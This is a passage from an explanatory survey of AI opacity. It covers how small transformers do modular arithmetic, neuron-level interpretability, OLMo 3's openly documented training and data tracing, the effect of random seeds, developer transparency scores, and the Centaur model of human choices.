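The example with p = 5 shows why this can work. The numbers 3 and 4 lie at 216° and 288°, and their midpoint is at 252°, 0.81 from the centre. The numbers 0 and 2 have the same sum modulo 5, and their midpoint is at 72°, 0.31 from the centre. These two midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, on a single line through it. The midpoints of all other pairs with this sum lie on the same line, so the line identifies the answer. The method is weak when a and b lie almost opposite each other, because their midpoint is then close to the centre, where all the lines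 meet. In that case, the network has to depend on its other frequencies.

Zhong and colleagues found that networks switched sharply between the two methods as the width of the network and the strength of its attention changed. Some networks ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel. Unlike the black hole networks, which had disagreed about new data, these networks gave the same answers by apparently different methods. This was discouraging for anyone who hoped to interpret large models, because it suggested that each new network might need a new explanation.

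The first analysis also proved hard to extend to other operations. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed a general version of the clock that would cover operations such as combining permutations of a list. But another team reverse-engineered networks trained on permutations under the same conditions and arrived at a different method.

More recent work has looked for one description that fits all these networks. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare the networks' method to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to recover a number from its remainders. Suppose a number below 91 leaves the remainder 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers 3, 10, 17 and so on leave the first remainder, and 10, 23, 36 and so on leave the second,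 but only 10 leaves both. A prime such as 113 has no smaller factors like 7 and 13, but each frequency still favours a loose group of answers. For example, frequency 14 favours the right answer and those 8 or 16 away from it. Only the right answer is in every frequency's group. McCracken and colleagues show that the number of frequencies a network needs for this grows only with the logarithm of p.

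Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compared the first-layer geometry of 703 trained networks. They also downloaded the original clock and pizza networks and found that the inputs in both formed the same flat disc, the shape that midpoints make. They conclude that the clock, as its discoverers described it, is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. A network that received the two numbers side by side instead of added together formed a doughnut-shaped surface, and the disc is a flattened version of it.

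These findings revise Nanda and colleagues' explanation of how the first layer works. The final scores still follow cos(w(a + b − c)), and the network still uses the five frequencies to compute them. Nanda and colleagues' ablations could not have distinguished the two methods, because they tested which quantities the output depends on, and both methods eventually produce the same quantities. Even for a task this simple, a well-tested explanation of a network can be right at one level and wrong at another. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) makes the related point that many different circuits can carry out one algorithm.

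He and colleagues give the most complete account so far. In their network, each unit learns one frequency and contributes a noisy score. With enough units, most of the noise cancels. They proved that in an idealised network the total score is proportional to −1 for most answers, with p/2 added for the right one and p/4 added for 2a and for 2b. With p = 23, a = 3 and b = 4, the right answer, 7, gets 10.5, the answers 6 and 8 get 4.75, and all others get −1. The two false peaks reflect the weakness in the pizza method. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports the same patterns for operations that combine several modular additions.

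### Which properties make a network opaque

The philosopher who distinguished inference-opacity (about a network's outputs) from training-opacity (about the origin of its parameters) also asked what causes each. Other writers have attributed opacity to five properties of deep networks. To test a property, the philosopher adds it to a model that everyone considers transparent and asks whether the model becomes opaque. These models include a small decision tree, which is a series of if-then questions, and naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies simple probabilities estimated from the data.

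| Property | Causes inference-opacity? | Causes training-opacity? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No | Nobody can follow a million nested questions, but each probability in a huge naive Bayes model is still easy to calculate from the data |
| Continuous values | No | No | Naive Bayes uses them and is easy to follow when small |
| Nonlinearity | No | No | Decision trees are nonlinear |
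| Parameters without a set meaning | No | No | A model can use one number as shorthand for several, as mass stands for volume times density |
| Training on examples in sequence | No | Yes | The order can change the result even with two parameters, unless the procedure is sure to reach the same one |

Some methods are large, trained in sequence and full of parameters without a set meaning, yet small versions of them are easy to follow. This is the reply to the objection that the properties might cause opacity only in combination. The philosopher found no example in the literature of a small model that is inference-opaque, and conjectures that there are none.

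The addition network seems at first to fit the claim about size, because nobody could have told from a list of its 227,000 parameters why it gave its answers. But Nanda and colleagues explained it without making it any smaller. The philosopher can answer that an explanation is a summary, which must be much shorter than the network but still faithful to it. The five-frequency account takes a few lines and captures 95 per cent of the variation in the scores. On this view, experts understand a small model that stands in for the large one. This weakens the claim, because a large network may stay opaque only until someone finds a good summary, although for some tasks there may be none.

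Networks that multiply modulo 113 are a harder case for the argument. Earlier analyses had found a dense mixture of frequencies in multiplication networks, which suggested a less interpretable method. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the wrong choice of mathematical description. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, so every number except 0 is a power of 2. To multiply 3 = 2³ by 4 = 2², one can add the exponents to get 5, subtract 4 because the powers repeat every four steps, and get 2¹ = 2, which is 12 mod 5. When the researchers relabelled the numbers by their exponents, the weights looked as orderly as in the addition network, showing that the networks multiplied by adding exponents.

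Both networks are one-layer transformers that work with numbers modulo 113, so size can hardly explain why researchers understood one three years before the other. Researchers lacked a suitable description of the one they understood later. This fits Beisbart's diagnosis that part of the difficulty is the lack of informative descriptions above the level of single weights. It also casts some doubt on the view that the fourth property, parameters without a set meaning, does not contribute to opacity, since such a description has to interpret those parameters.

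Neither network refutes the conjecture, because neither is small enough to take in at a glance. A hand-built network for p = 5 might have an embedding of only ten numbers, five cosines and five sines. Anyone who knows trigonometry would soon recognise them, and the definition refers to experts, so this network isn't a counterexample either. But it shows that being small helps only people who have the right concepts. The conjecture also sets no limit on what counts as small. If a small model is one that experts can understand by inspection, the conjecture is true by definition.

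The case also bears on training-opacity. Each step used all the training pairs, so their order cannot have influenced which frequencies the network learned. The data have little influence on this either. Multiplying every number in the full addition table by the same factor gives the same table in a different order, but with the frequencies exchanged, so the full table cannot favour one frequency over another.

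He and colleagues found that the random starting weights determine which frequency each unit learns. At the start, each unit contains a little of every frequency. All of them grow during training, and the stronger a frequency gets, the faster it grows. The one that comes to dominate is normally the one that starts out strongest and whose input and output weights are best aligned. They proved this for small starting weights and units that square their input, which is simpler than the standard design. In that setting, the starting weights are enough to predict which frequency each unit will learn.

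This is compatible with the philosopher's argument that dependence on order is enough to cause training-opacity, but that argument leaves out a second source, the starting weights. Order and starting weights matter only because the task has several good solutions and training can reach any of them. The starting weights are easier to study than a sequence of millions of examples, and in this case mathematicians have explained most of their effect. Some of the opacity remains, because single-layer networks without a trainable embedding learn all the possible frequencies, whereas those with an embedding or more layers learn only a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered how to cause this change but do not know why it happens.

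### From one circuit to large models

The first analysis took a great deal of manual work for a single task with a known answer. Nanda and colleagues acknowledged that larger models contain many more circuits and that their measurements would not carry over to other tasks. A more basic obstacle was that a single unit, or neuron, in a larger network often seemed to respond to unrelated things, whereas most units in the addition network follow a single frequency. In a famous example, one neuron in an image network responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses each neuron to represent several unrelated concepts. Many researchers therefore stopped studying neurons directly and trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts.

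Several studies in 2026 suggest that this was too pessimistic. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a language model's computations can be described as sparsely with its neurons as with the features of an autoencoder. In October, Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, counted positive and negative activity separately and estimated that about 90 per cent of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job. Another 7 per cent have two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 per cent of neurons by its most generous measure.

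Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, now thinks that most neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs can be explained by how they developed during training. He followed a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Its jobs look unrelated if one sees only the end of training. He warns that the 90 per cent figure is preliminary and depends on what counts as a single job and how strong a response must be to matter.

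His colleagues tested the idea more systematically on another model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activity they measured raised the loss by only 2.9 per cent. Using short written descriptions of the neurons, a second model could distinguish passages that a neuron responded to from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. That is a fairly easy comparison, and the researchers accept that some neurons do mix several jobs.

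In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic study, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons contribute to the output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent of the sampled cases or fewer. One neuron responds to both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. These triggers look unrelated, but the neuron promotes the name John in both cases. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although these mostly represent related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, they used neurons to detect harmful text, which worked better than searching for keywords but usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

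Size remains a problem even when neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep their loss from rising by more than 2.9 per cent. As models grow, the share of neurons they need falls, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. If size causes inference-opacity, the number matters more than the share, because nobody can keep track of 286,000 neurons at once, however clear each one is.

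Labelling the parts of a network is also different from knowing its method. Researchers could label most units in the addition network by frequency in 2023, but two years later they were still revising their account of how the first layer combines a and b. They could test each version against the complete addition table. A language model has no such table, because people can always give it inputs that nobody has tried. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one of the original aims of this research was to anticipate problems before they appear in use. To do that, researchers need descriptions of neurons that hold for inputs unlike the ones they studied.

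## OLMo 3: a language model whose whole training is public

Most developers of large language models keep their training data secret, so outsiders who cannot explain such a model don't know how much of its opacity comes from secrecy and how much from training itself. OLMo 3 makes it possible to separate the two. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, released it in November 2025 together with its training data, code, logs and copies of the parameters from many points in training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how they trained two versions, with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026) presents a newer fully open family, but its largest model has only 2.7 billion parameters, and Ai2 released these models without the tuning that turns a language model into an assistant.

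A language model predicts the next token of a text. As in the aftershock network, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains each next token. The table lists the stages that produced the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers.

| Stage | Amount of data | What people decided | What they left to models or automatic methods |
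|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering web text | 252.6 billion documents, cut to 9.7 billion | Filtering rules, examples of good text | Topic and quality score of each document |
| Choosing the mixture | 9.3 trillion tokens, cut to 5.9 trillion | Test tasks, limit on repetition | Share of each topic |
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens | Architecture, learning rate | Values of the parameters, here and in every later stage |
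| Midtraining | 100 billion tokens, in each of two runs | Skills to improve, final mixture | Writing more than half of the text |
| Long documents | 100 billion tokens | Share of long text | Writing practice questions |
| Supervised tuning | 2.25 million examples | Sources of questions, filters | Writing the reasoning and answers |
| Preference tuning | 200,000 pairs of answers | Which model's answers to prefer | Writing both answers |
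| Reinforcement learning | 105,000 tasks | Tasks, rules for scoring | Scoring answers in open conversation |

### From the web to a training set

Most of the text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion documents from before 2025. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, and pages that were not in English, too short, too long or too repetitive. About 15 per cent of the documents remained.

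The team first removed exact duplicates, which cut the collection by two thirds, to 12.8 billion documents. Software then kept only the most recent version of near-duplicates, such as the same article on two sites with different headers, which left 9.8 billion. Finally, it deleted the extra copies of repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, which made up 14 per cent of the remaining text. The team removed all these copies so that it could decide which documents to repeat.

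To make that decision, they trained a small classifier to give each document a quality score. Its examples of good text came mainly from collections of chatbot conversations and from a forum where people explain things in simple terms, and its examples of bad text were a sample of ordinary web pages. The score therefore measures how closely a document resembles the chosen sources, and a poem or a court judgment could score low because its style differs. People chose the examples, but nobody read the billions of documents the classifier scored. A second classifier sorted the documents into 24 topics.

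The next largest source was academic PDFs. Ai2's crawler gathered 238 million of them, and an AI model converted them into plain text. The team then used two of Google's Gemma models to check for documents with private information, such as bank statements, and removed 4.9 per cent of the collection based on the results.

To choose the mixture, Ettinger and colleagues trained many small models, each with 30 million parameters, on 3 billion tokens in randomly varied proportions. Their rule of thumb was five models per category, or about 120 for 24 topics. They scored each model by how well it predicted the right answers to test questions:

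bits per byte = −log₂ p(answer) / number of bytes in the answer.

A model that gives a four-letter answer a probability of 1/16 scores 4/4 = 1. Lower scores are better. For each test task, a regression estimated how the score depended on the mixture. A search then found the mixture with the best predicted average score, provided that no category appeared more than about four to seven times.

The search greatly raised the share of science, mathematics and software in the web text. In a check on models with a billion parameters, the new mixture improved the average score by 0.056 bits per byte, though results were slightly worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The largest OLMo 3 model is about 1,000 times the size of the trial models and was trained on about 1,800 times as much text. The choice of its mixture therefore depends on the assumption that data which help a very small model will also help a large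 one.

| Source | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Program code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Mathematical web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| Scientific papers with LaTeX markup | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% |

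The code appears about three times on average. Within each web topic, the documents with the highest quality scores could appear up to seven times, and the team dropped those with the lowest.

### Pretraining and midtraining

Pretraining the larger model took about 45 days on up to 1,024 graphics chips. Gradient descent adjusted the parameters several hundred thousand times, using about 8 million tokens for each step. At $2 per chip-hour, the whole process from pretraining to the first release would have cost $2.75 million, excluding the research that went into the recipe.

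The next stage, midtraining, used only 100 billion tokens, which the team selected to improve mathematics, coding, question answering and reasoning. To test a candidate source, they usually trained a model further on an equal mix of 5 billion tokens from the source and 5 billion tokens of web text, then compared it with a model trained further on web text alone. For mathematics, they considered 25 sources in 80 such trials.

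Midtraining raised the smaller model's score in mathematics from 23.5 to 59.8, although it added less than 2 per cent to the amount of training text. In trials, a model trained on a mixture without mathematics, code or reasoning scored 27.5 in mathematics. A model trained on a mixture that emphasised them scored 60.8, but did 8.5 points worse than the first on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology. The final mixture was a compromise between the two.

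The team ran midtraining twice for the larger model, with different seeds. The two resulting models scored 66.8 and 65.4 in mathematics. The team then averaged their weights to make a third model, which scored 69.7 and went on to the next stage.

About 58 per cent of the midtraining tokens came from sources that Ettinger and colleagues label synthetic. For one of these sources, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, and for another, Alibaba's Qwen3 rewrote mathematical web pages. A later stage of training drew about a third of its tokens from long documents and increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens.

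### Three kinds of tuning

In supervised tuning, the team trained the model on questions with worked reasoning and answers. Some of the questions came from real chatbot users. Other models, mainly Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, wrote most of the reasoning and answers. The team filtered out unfinished reasoning, mentions of other developers, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. They compared candidate versions using benchmarks and an informal "vibe test", in which they asked the models questions and judged the answers.

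Preference tuning uses two answers to the same question, a preferred answer a and a rejected answer b. The standard loss for a pair is

loss = −ln σ(β[ln(p(a)/p₀(a)) − ln(p(b)/p₀(b))]).

Here p is an answer's probability under the current model, p₀ is its probability before this stage began, β is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid function. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In many earlier projects, a person or a model judged which answer was better. Ettinger and colleagues instead assumed that the larger of two models gave the better answer. They took every preferred answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and every rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. Further supervised tuning on the larger model's answers had made OLMo 3 worse, but training it to prefer those answers over the smaller model's improved it.

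The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a task, and each answer receives a reward. For about 80 per cent of the tasks, a program can determine the reward, such as by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code on test cases. No program can check answers in open conversation, so another language model, Qwen3, scores them from 0 to 1. Training then makes an answer more or less likely depending on its reward minus the group's average. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25, so each right answer gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all eight are right, every value is zero and the model learns nothing, so the team discards such groups.

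The original release went through 750 steps of reinforcement learning. Ai2 continued training to 2,300 steps for an update, OLMo 3.1, and stopped because it ran out of computing time. The extra steps raised the model's score on a 2025 mathematics competition from 72.5 to 78.1 but lowered its score on a test of general conversation from 74.2 to 69.1.

### Finding matching text

Because the training data are public, anyone can check whether a passage from a model's answer occurs in them, using Ai2's tool OlmoTrace. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a version for the earlier OLMo 2 that searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer.

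The search is fast because it uses a suffix array, an alphabetical list of every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow it. For the text "to be or not to be", the list is:

1. be
2. be or not to be
3. not to be
4. or not to be
5. to be
6. to be or not to be

Both occurrences of "to be" are now next to each other at the end. A computer can find them the way a person might look up a word in a dictionary, by opening it in the middle, discarding the half that can't contain the word, and repeating this with the half that remains. For 4.6 trillion positions, this takes about 42 steps.

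OlmoTrace finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the training data. It keeps about one passage for every 20 tokens of the answer, choosing the most unusual ones, whose tokens' frequencies have the lowest product. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how closely their words match the conversation. In one example, a model correctly solved a competition problem that required the number of ways to choose four things from ten. OlmoTrace found the same line of calculation, with its result of 210, in the tuning data.

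Liu and colleagues warn against interpreting such a document as a cause of the output. The model might have given 210 without that document, because it had learned the general method from thousands of other calculations. A match shows only that the passage was available during training. To call the passage a cause, one would have to know that the answer would have been different without it.

Ettinger and colleagues found an example of the difference when they searched their midtraining sources for benchmark questions. The sources contained all of GSM8K, a well-known test of school mathematics. OLMo 3 did better on GSM8K after they removed the leaked questions and repeated midtraining, although one would expect leaked questions to inflate the score. Developers of another open model, who had seen the same effect, attributed it to a difference in format between the leaked questions and the test.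 On DROP, a reading test, removing the leaked material by contrast lowered the score substantially.

Word-for-word search can also miss real sources, because a model can learn a fact from a document that words it differently. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OlmoTrace on code with renamed variables. OlmoTrace worked well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, it ranked the true source far lower than a rival method did, because the new names broke the match into short pieces that many documents share.

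### Estimating influence

Influence estimates address the causal question directly. They estimate how much an output would change if training had left out a given document. The only sure way to find out is to train the model again without the document, which for the larger OLMo 3 would take weeks on 1,024 chips each time. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang adapted an approximation from statistics to neural networks:

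change in the loss on output t ≈ gₜᵀ H⁻¹ g_d.

Here g_d is the slope of the loss on document d with respect to every parameter, and gₜ is the slope of the loss on the output. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how the loss curves around the final parameters. A large positive value means the model would have given the output a lower probability without the document.

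The one-parameter model ŷ = wx illustrates this. With the examples (2, 3) and (1, 0), the total loss is lowest at w = 1.2. There, the slope of the loss on (1, 0) is 2.4, and the second derivative of the total loss is 10. The formula therefore predicts that leaving out (1, 0) would raise w by 2.4/10 = 0.24, to 1.44. The correct value is 1.5, where the loss on (2, 3) alone is lowest. For the input 10, the estimated w gives a prediction of 14.4, while retraining gives 15. The estimate is off because H still includes the omitted example. One document among billions hardly affects H, so this particular error becomes negligible in a large training set.

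Other problems get worse as models and training sets grow. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it. They also need the slope for every document, and calculating all of these takes about as much computing as training on the whole set once. Liu and colleagues consider the method intractable for trillions of tokens, so OlmoTrace searches for matches instead.

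The formula also assumes that training ended at a low point of the loss and that leaving out a document would lead to another low point nearby. But developers stop pretraining after a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the loss has reached a low point, and a small change early in training can leave the network with very different weights. The formula also handles duplicates poorly. If 50 documents state the same fact, leaving out any one of them changes almost nothing, so each gets an influence near zero even though together they taught the model the fact.

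The estimates are also hard to test. *TRAK* (2023), which introduced a method that needs less computation, used a benchmark in which researchers tune a language model on a set of short texts and pick out the facts it gets right only after tuning. An influence method must then retrieve the texts that state each fact. A method can therefore score well by finding relevant text, which again need not be the text that caused the model to learn the fact.

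Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) applied influence estimates to the smaller OLMo 3 in *Capability Provenance in Language Models*. They found the scores of single documents too noisy to show which parts of the data support which abilities, so they sorted a sample of the pretraining data into 576 groups, one for each combination of 24 topics and 24 formats, and added up the scores within each group. Social reasoning and scientific reasoning drew on clearly different groups. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack*, writing with a lot of dialogue about relationships between people had an outsized influence on social reasoning.

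Matlin and colleagues checked this by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the effect of chosen text on a model. Unlearning high-scoring text on literature harmed the model's social reasoning more than unlearning randomly chosen text on the same topic. They call this a partial causal validation, which is fair because a model that has unlearned a text may differ from one that was never trained on it.

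Tracing an effect to single training examples may be more practical in tuning, where the datasets are thousands of times smaller. In September 2026, Ai2 reported that the interpretability company Goodfire had used Ai2's open tuning data to trace unwanted behaviour to individual preference examples and test ways to correct it.

Controlled trials, in which researchers change one thing and train again rather than estimate influence, give the firmest evidence about the effect of data. In one trial, Ettinger and colleagues added the special markers that separate turns in a chat to some of the midtraining data, and the model's GSM8K score dropped from 49 to 0. When they used ordinary text in place of the markers, the score was 46, so the markers caused the drop. The model had started to produce the markers in its answers, and the scoring program could no longer read those answers.

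### The same training with ten seeds

Any claim about what a document did to a model also depends on the particular training run. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) investigated how much runs differ. They used Pythia, an older family of open language models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They added nine new runs to the original one for each size, all on the same 300 billion tokens. The ten runs differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and how documents were shuffled into batches.

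Average accuracy was much the same from seed to seed. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, both at the largest size, and in both the training loss had suddenly jumped. The individual answers were less stable. Van der Wal and colleagues compared them with Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of questions on which two models agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If the questions have four options and each model picks all four equally often, pₑ is 0.25 and a κ of 0.5 means that pₒ is 0.625. Two models with nearly the same score would then give different answers to three questions in eight.

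Agreement was higher early in training, at about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, and then fell to its final level. One likely reason is that language models at first rely mostly on how common each word is, which is the same for every seed, and diverge as they learn to use the context.

The models in this study were small, and on several of the tests even the largest did no better than guessing. Larger models should agree more often on easy questions, because they should more often give the one right answer. On hard questions, the seed may still matter a great deal. The experiment changed the starting weights and the data order together, so these results do not show how much each contributed.

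Olmicro also shows that averages are stable. Ai2 fitted a line to the average scores of the four smaller models, and the line predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points. Developers can therefore forecast a model's average performance fairly well before they train it, but neither result helps them predict its answer to a particular question.

If a new seed changes more than a third of a model's answers, it will often change an answer more than removing one document would. An influence estimate from a single run may therefore reflect that run's seed more than the document's usual effect. To measure the usual effect, researchers would have to compare several runs that include the document with several that don't.

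### What other developers disclose

Few developers publish enough for any of this work. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose about their main models. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives an average score of 40 in December 2025. Stanford CRFM reported an average of 58 in the previous edition, in 2024. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the later edition introduced new indicators and covered new companies.

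In 2024, companies disclosed least about what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, meeting 46 per cent of the indicators in this area. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that in 2025 the four companies that sell only to other businesses scored about five times as many points in this area as the other nine. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* gives xAI and the image company Midjourney 14 points each and says they share nothing about the data behind their models.

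Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large developers, ranked in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little incentive to aim for a high one. The scores depend partly on what companies say about themselves. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven of the 13 companies, including Google and OpenAI, submitted their own reports, and the Stanford team compiled reports for the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek.

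Sullivan's inductive learning hypothesis and Durán's reliabilism both depend on evidence that a model succeeds on new cases. If the model is closed, only its developer can check whether a case is new. Ettinger and colleagues found complete test sets in public collections that many developers could have used for training. A chemist who tests a closed model on published problems cannot rule out that it was trained on the solutions. Unpublished problems avoid this, but they take a lot of work to write and may no longer be secret once the chemist has sent them to the developer's servers.

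A model with public weights but secret data can mislead researchers in the same way. In some reinforcement learning experiments, models improved about as much with wrong rewards as with correct ones. Ettinger and colleagues cite evidence that this can happen when the test questions were in the model's earlier training data. To let others study this effect, they released versions of OLMo 3 trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, using tasks they had checked for overlap with the earlier data.

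### What publication leaves opaque

Opacity comes from secrecy when the developer's own staff could answer a question that outsiders can't. OpenAI's staff, for example, can look up whether a test question was in their training data, and outsiders don't know only because the company keeps this secret. Ai2's staff have complete access to OLMo 3, so if they cannot say why it gives a certain answer, the cause must be something other than secrecy.

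One exception is the text that other models wrote. Alibaba has not published the training data for Qwen3, which wrote both answers in the preference pairs and judged open conversation. Researchers can trace a habit in OLMo 3's reasoning to a Qwen answer, but not to the data Qwen learned it from. This gap is due to secrecy that Ai2 has no power to end. Open developers could avoid it by using only text from people and other fully open models, as Ai2 did when it used OLMo 2 for its long documents, but they would have to give up some of the strongest models.

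Anyone can download OLMo 3's training data, but there is too much text for a person to read, which makes it opaque in Humphreys' sense. The pretraining mixture contains 3.87 billion documents, and someone who read one per minute without a break would need more than 7,000 years to finish. People therefore know this text through search tools, samples and the labels of automatic classifiers, and their picture of it depends on how good these are.

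Someone who read all the training text would still not know how it produced the parameters. This is the problem of training-opacity, and Ai2's methods reflect it. Ettinger and colleagues write that the theory of tuning, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is less developed than the theory of pretraining, so they ran each stage several times with different settings and kept the best result. They chose data sources in much the same way. In Ratti's terms, they could track how well each choice worked but could seldom trace how it had its effect.

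Open models allow others to repeat the training, and this is becoming easier. Pretraining the smallest Olmicro takes about a day on a single machine with eight chips. A university laboratory could train it ten times with a certain kind of text and ten times without, and directly measure the effect that influence estimates only approximate. The results would be more reliable for groups of documents than for single ones, whose effects would probably be too small to distinguish from the differences between random seeds. They would also hold only for a model with 275 million parameters, and the study of average scores across model sizes gives little reason to expect that the same documents would affect a model a hundred times larger in the same way.

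## Centaur: a language model tuned to predict human choices

Tuning turned OLMo 3 into an assistant, but scientists can also use tuning to turn a general language model into a model of something they study. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3.1 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to predict what a person will do next in a psychology experiment. They called the tuned model Centaur. Outsiders can inspect the data used to tune Centaur, but they can't inspect the far larger body of text that Llama learned from, because Meta, which trained Llama, released the parameters but not the training data.

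Psychologists usually build a separate model for each kind of behaviour. Prospect theory, for example, describes how people choose between gambles but doesn't cover how they learn. In 1990 the psychologist Allen Newell called for unified theories of the mind. Binz and colleagues see a single model that predicts behaviour in any experiment as a step towards such a theory.

### Experiments written out as text

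The tuning data, called Psych-101, cover 160 experiments, 60,092 participants and 10,681,650 choices, or about 178 choices per person. Participants chose between slot machines with unknown payouts, weighed up gambles, memorised lists or learned to sort objects into categories. Binz and colleagues picked experiments that had public data on every choice and that could be described in words without losing much information.

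They transcribed the experiments by hand, turning each participant's whole session into one text. Each text begins with the instructions and then lists what the participant saw, which key they pressed and what happened. In one experiment, people learned which trees grow well in two gardens. In a typical entry, the participant sees a tree with leafiness 4 and branchiness 1 in the North garden and presses J to reject it, and the outcome is that planting it would have earned 50 points. Double angle brackets mark each choice.

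The loss was the usual −ln p for the next token, but it counted only the tokens inside the brackets. Centaur therefore learned to predict choices, not the wording of the instructions. Tuning went through the data only once, because longer training led to overfitting, and took about five days on a single graphics chip.

### Low-rank tuning

Binz and colleagues left all of Llama's original weights fixed and added small matrices beside them. If a layer multiplies its input X by a weight matrix W, the tuned layer computes

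Y = XW + αXL₁L₂.

L₁ and L₂ are the added matrices, and α is a constant that scales their contribution. If W has h rows and o columns, then L₁ has h rows and r columns, and L₂ has r rows and o columns. The rank, r, was 8 for Centaur.

With a rank of 1, L₁ is a single column and L₂ a single row. If they are (1, 2) and (3, 4), their product has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8), and the second row is twice the first. With a rank of 8, every row of the change is a mixture of the same eight rows. Tuning can therefore, in effect, alter every weight, but only in a few coordinated ways.

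This leaves far fewer weights to train. One of Llama's weight matrices has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, or 67,108,864 weights. The two matrices added beside it have 8,192 × 8 = 65,536 weights each, or 131,072 together, which is 1/512 of the original number. Across the whole model, the added parameters number roughly 100 million, or 0.15 per cent of Llama's total.

### New participants and new tasks

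Binz and colleagues tuned Centaur on 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with untuned Llama and with 14 established cognitive and statistical models, each designed for certain tasks. The table gives the average of −ln p over the choices people made, so lower scores are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
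| Familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot machine task with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A score of 0.44 means that Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64 per cent (e^−0.44), compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat them in all but one experiment, though an earlier preprint, *Centaur* (2024), lists two exceptions, one of them a slot machine task. Versions of Llama that other developers had tuned for conversation or reasoning did no better than the original Llama, so Centaur's gain came from the behavioural data rather than from tuning in general.

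The comparison favours Centaur in one respect. Centaur received all of a participant's earlier choices and could adapt to that person's habits, whereas each specialised model used a single set of parameters for all participants.

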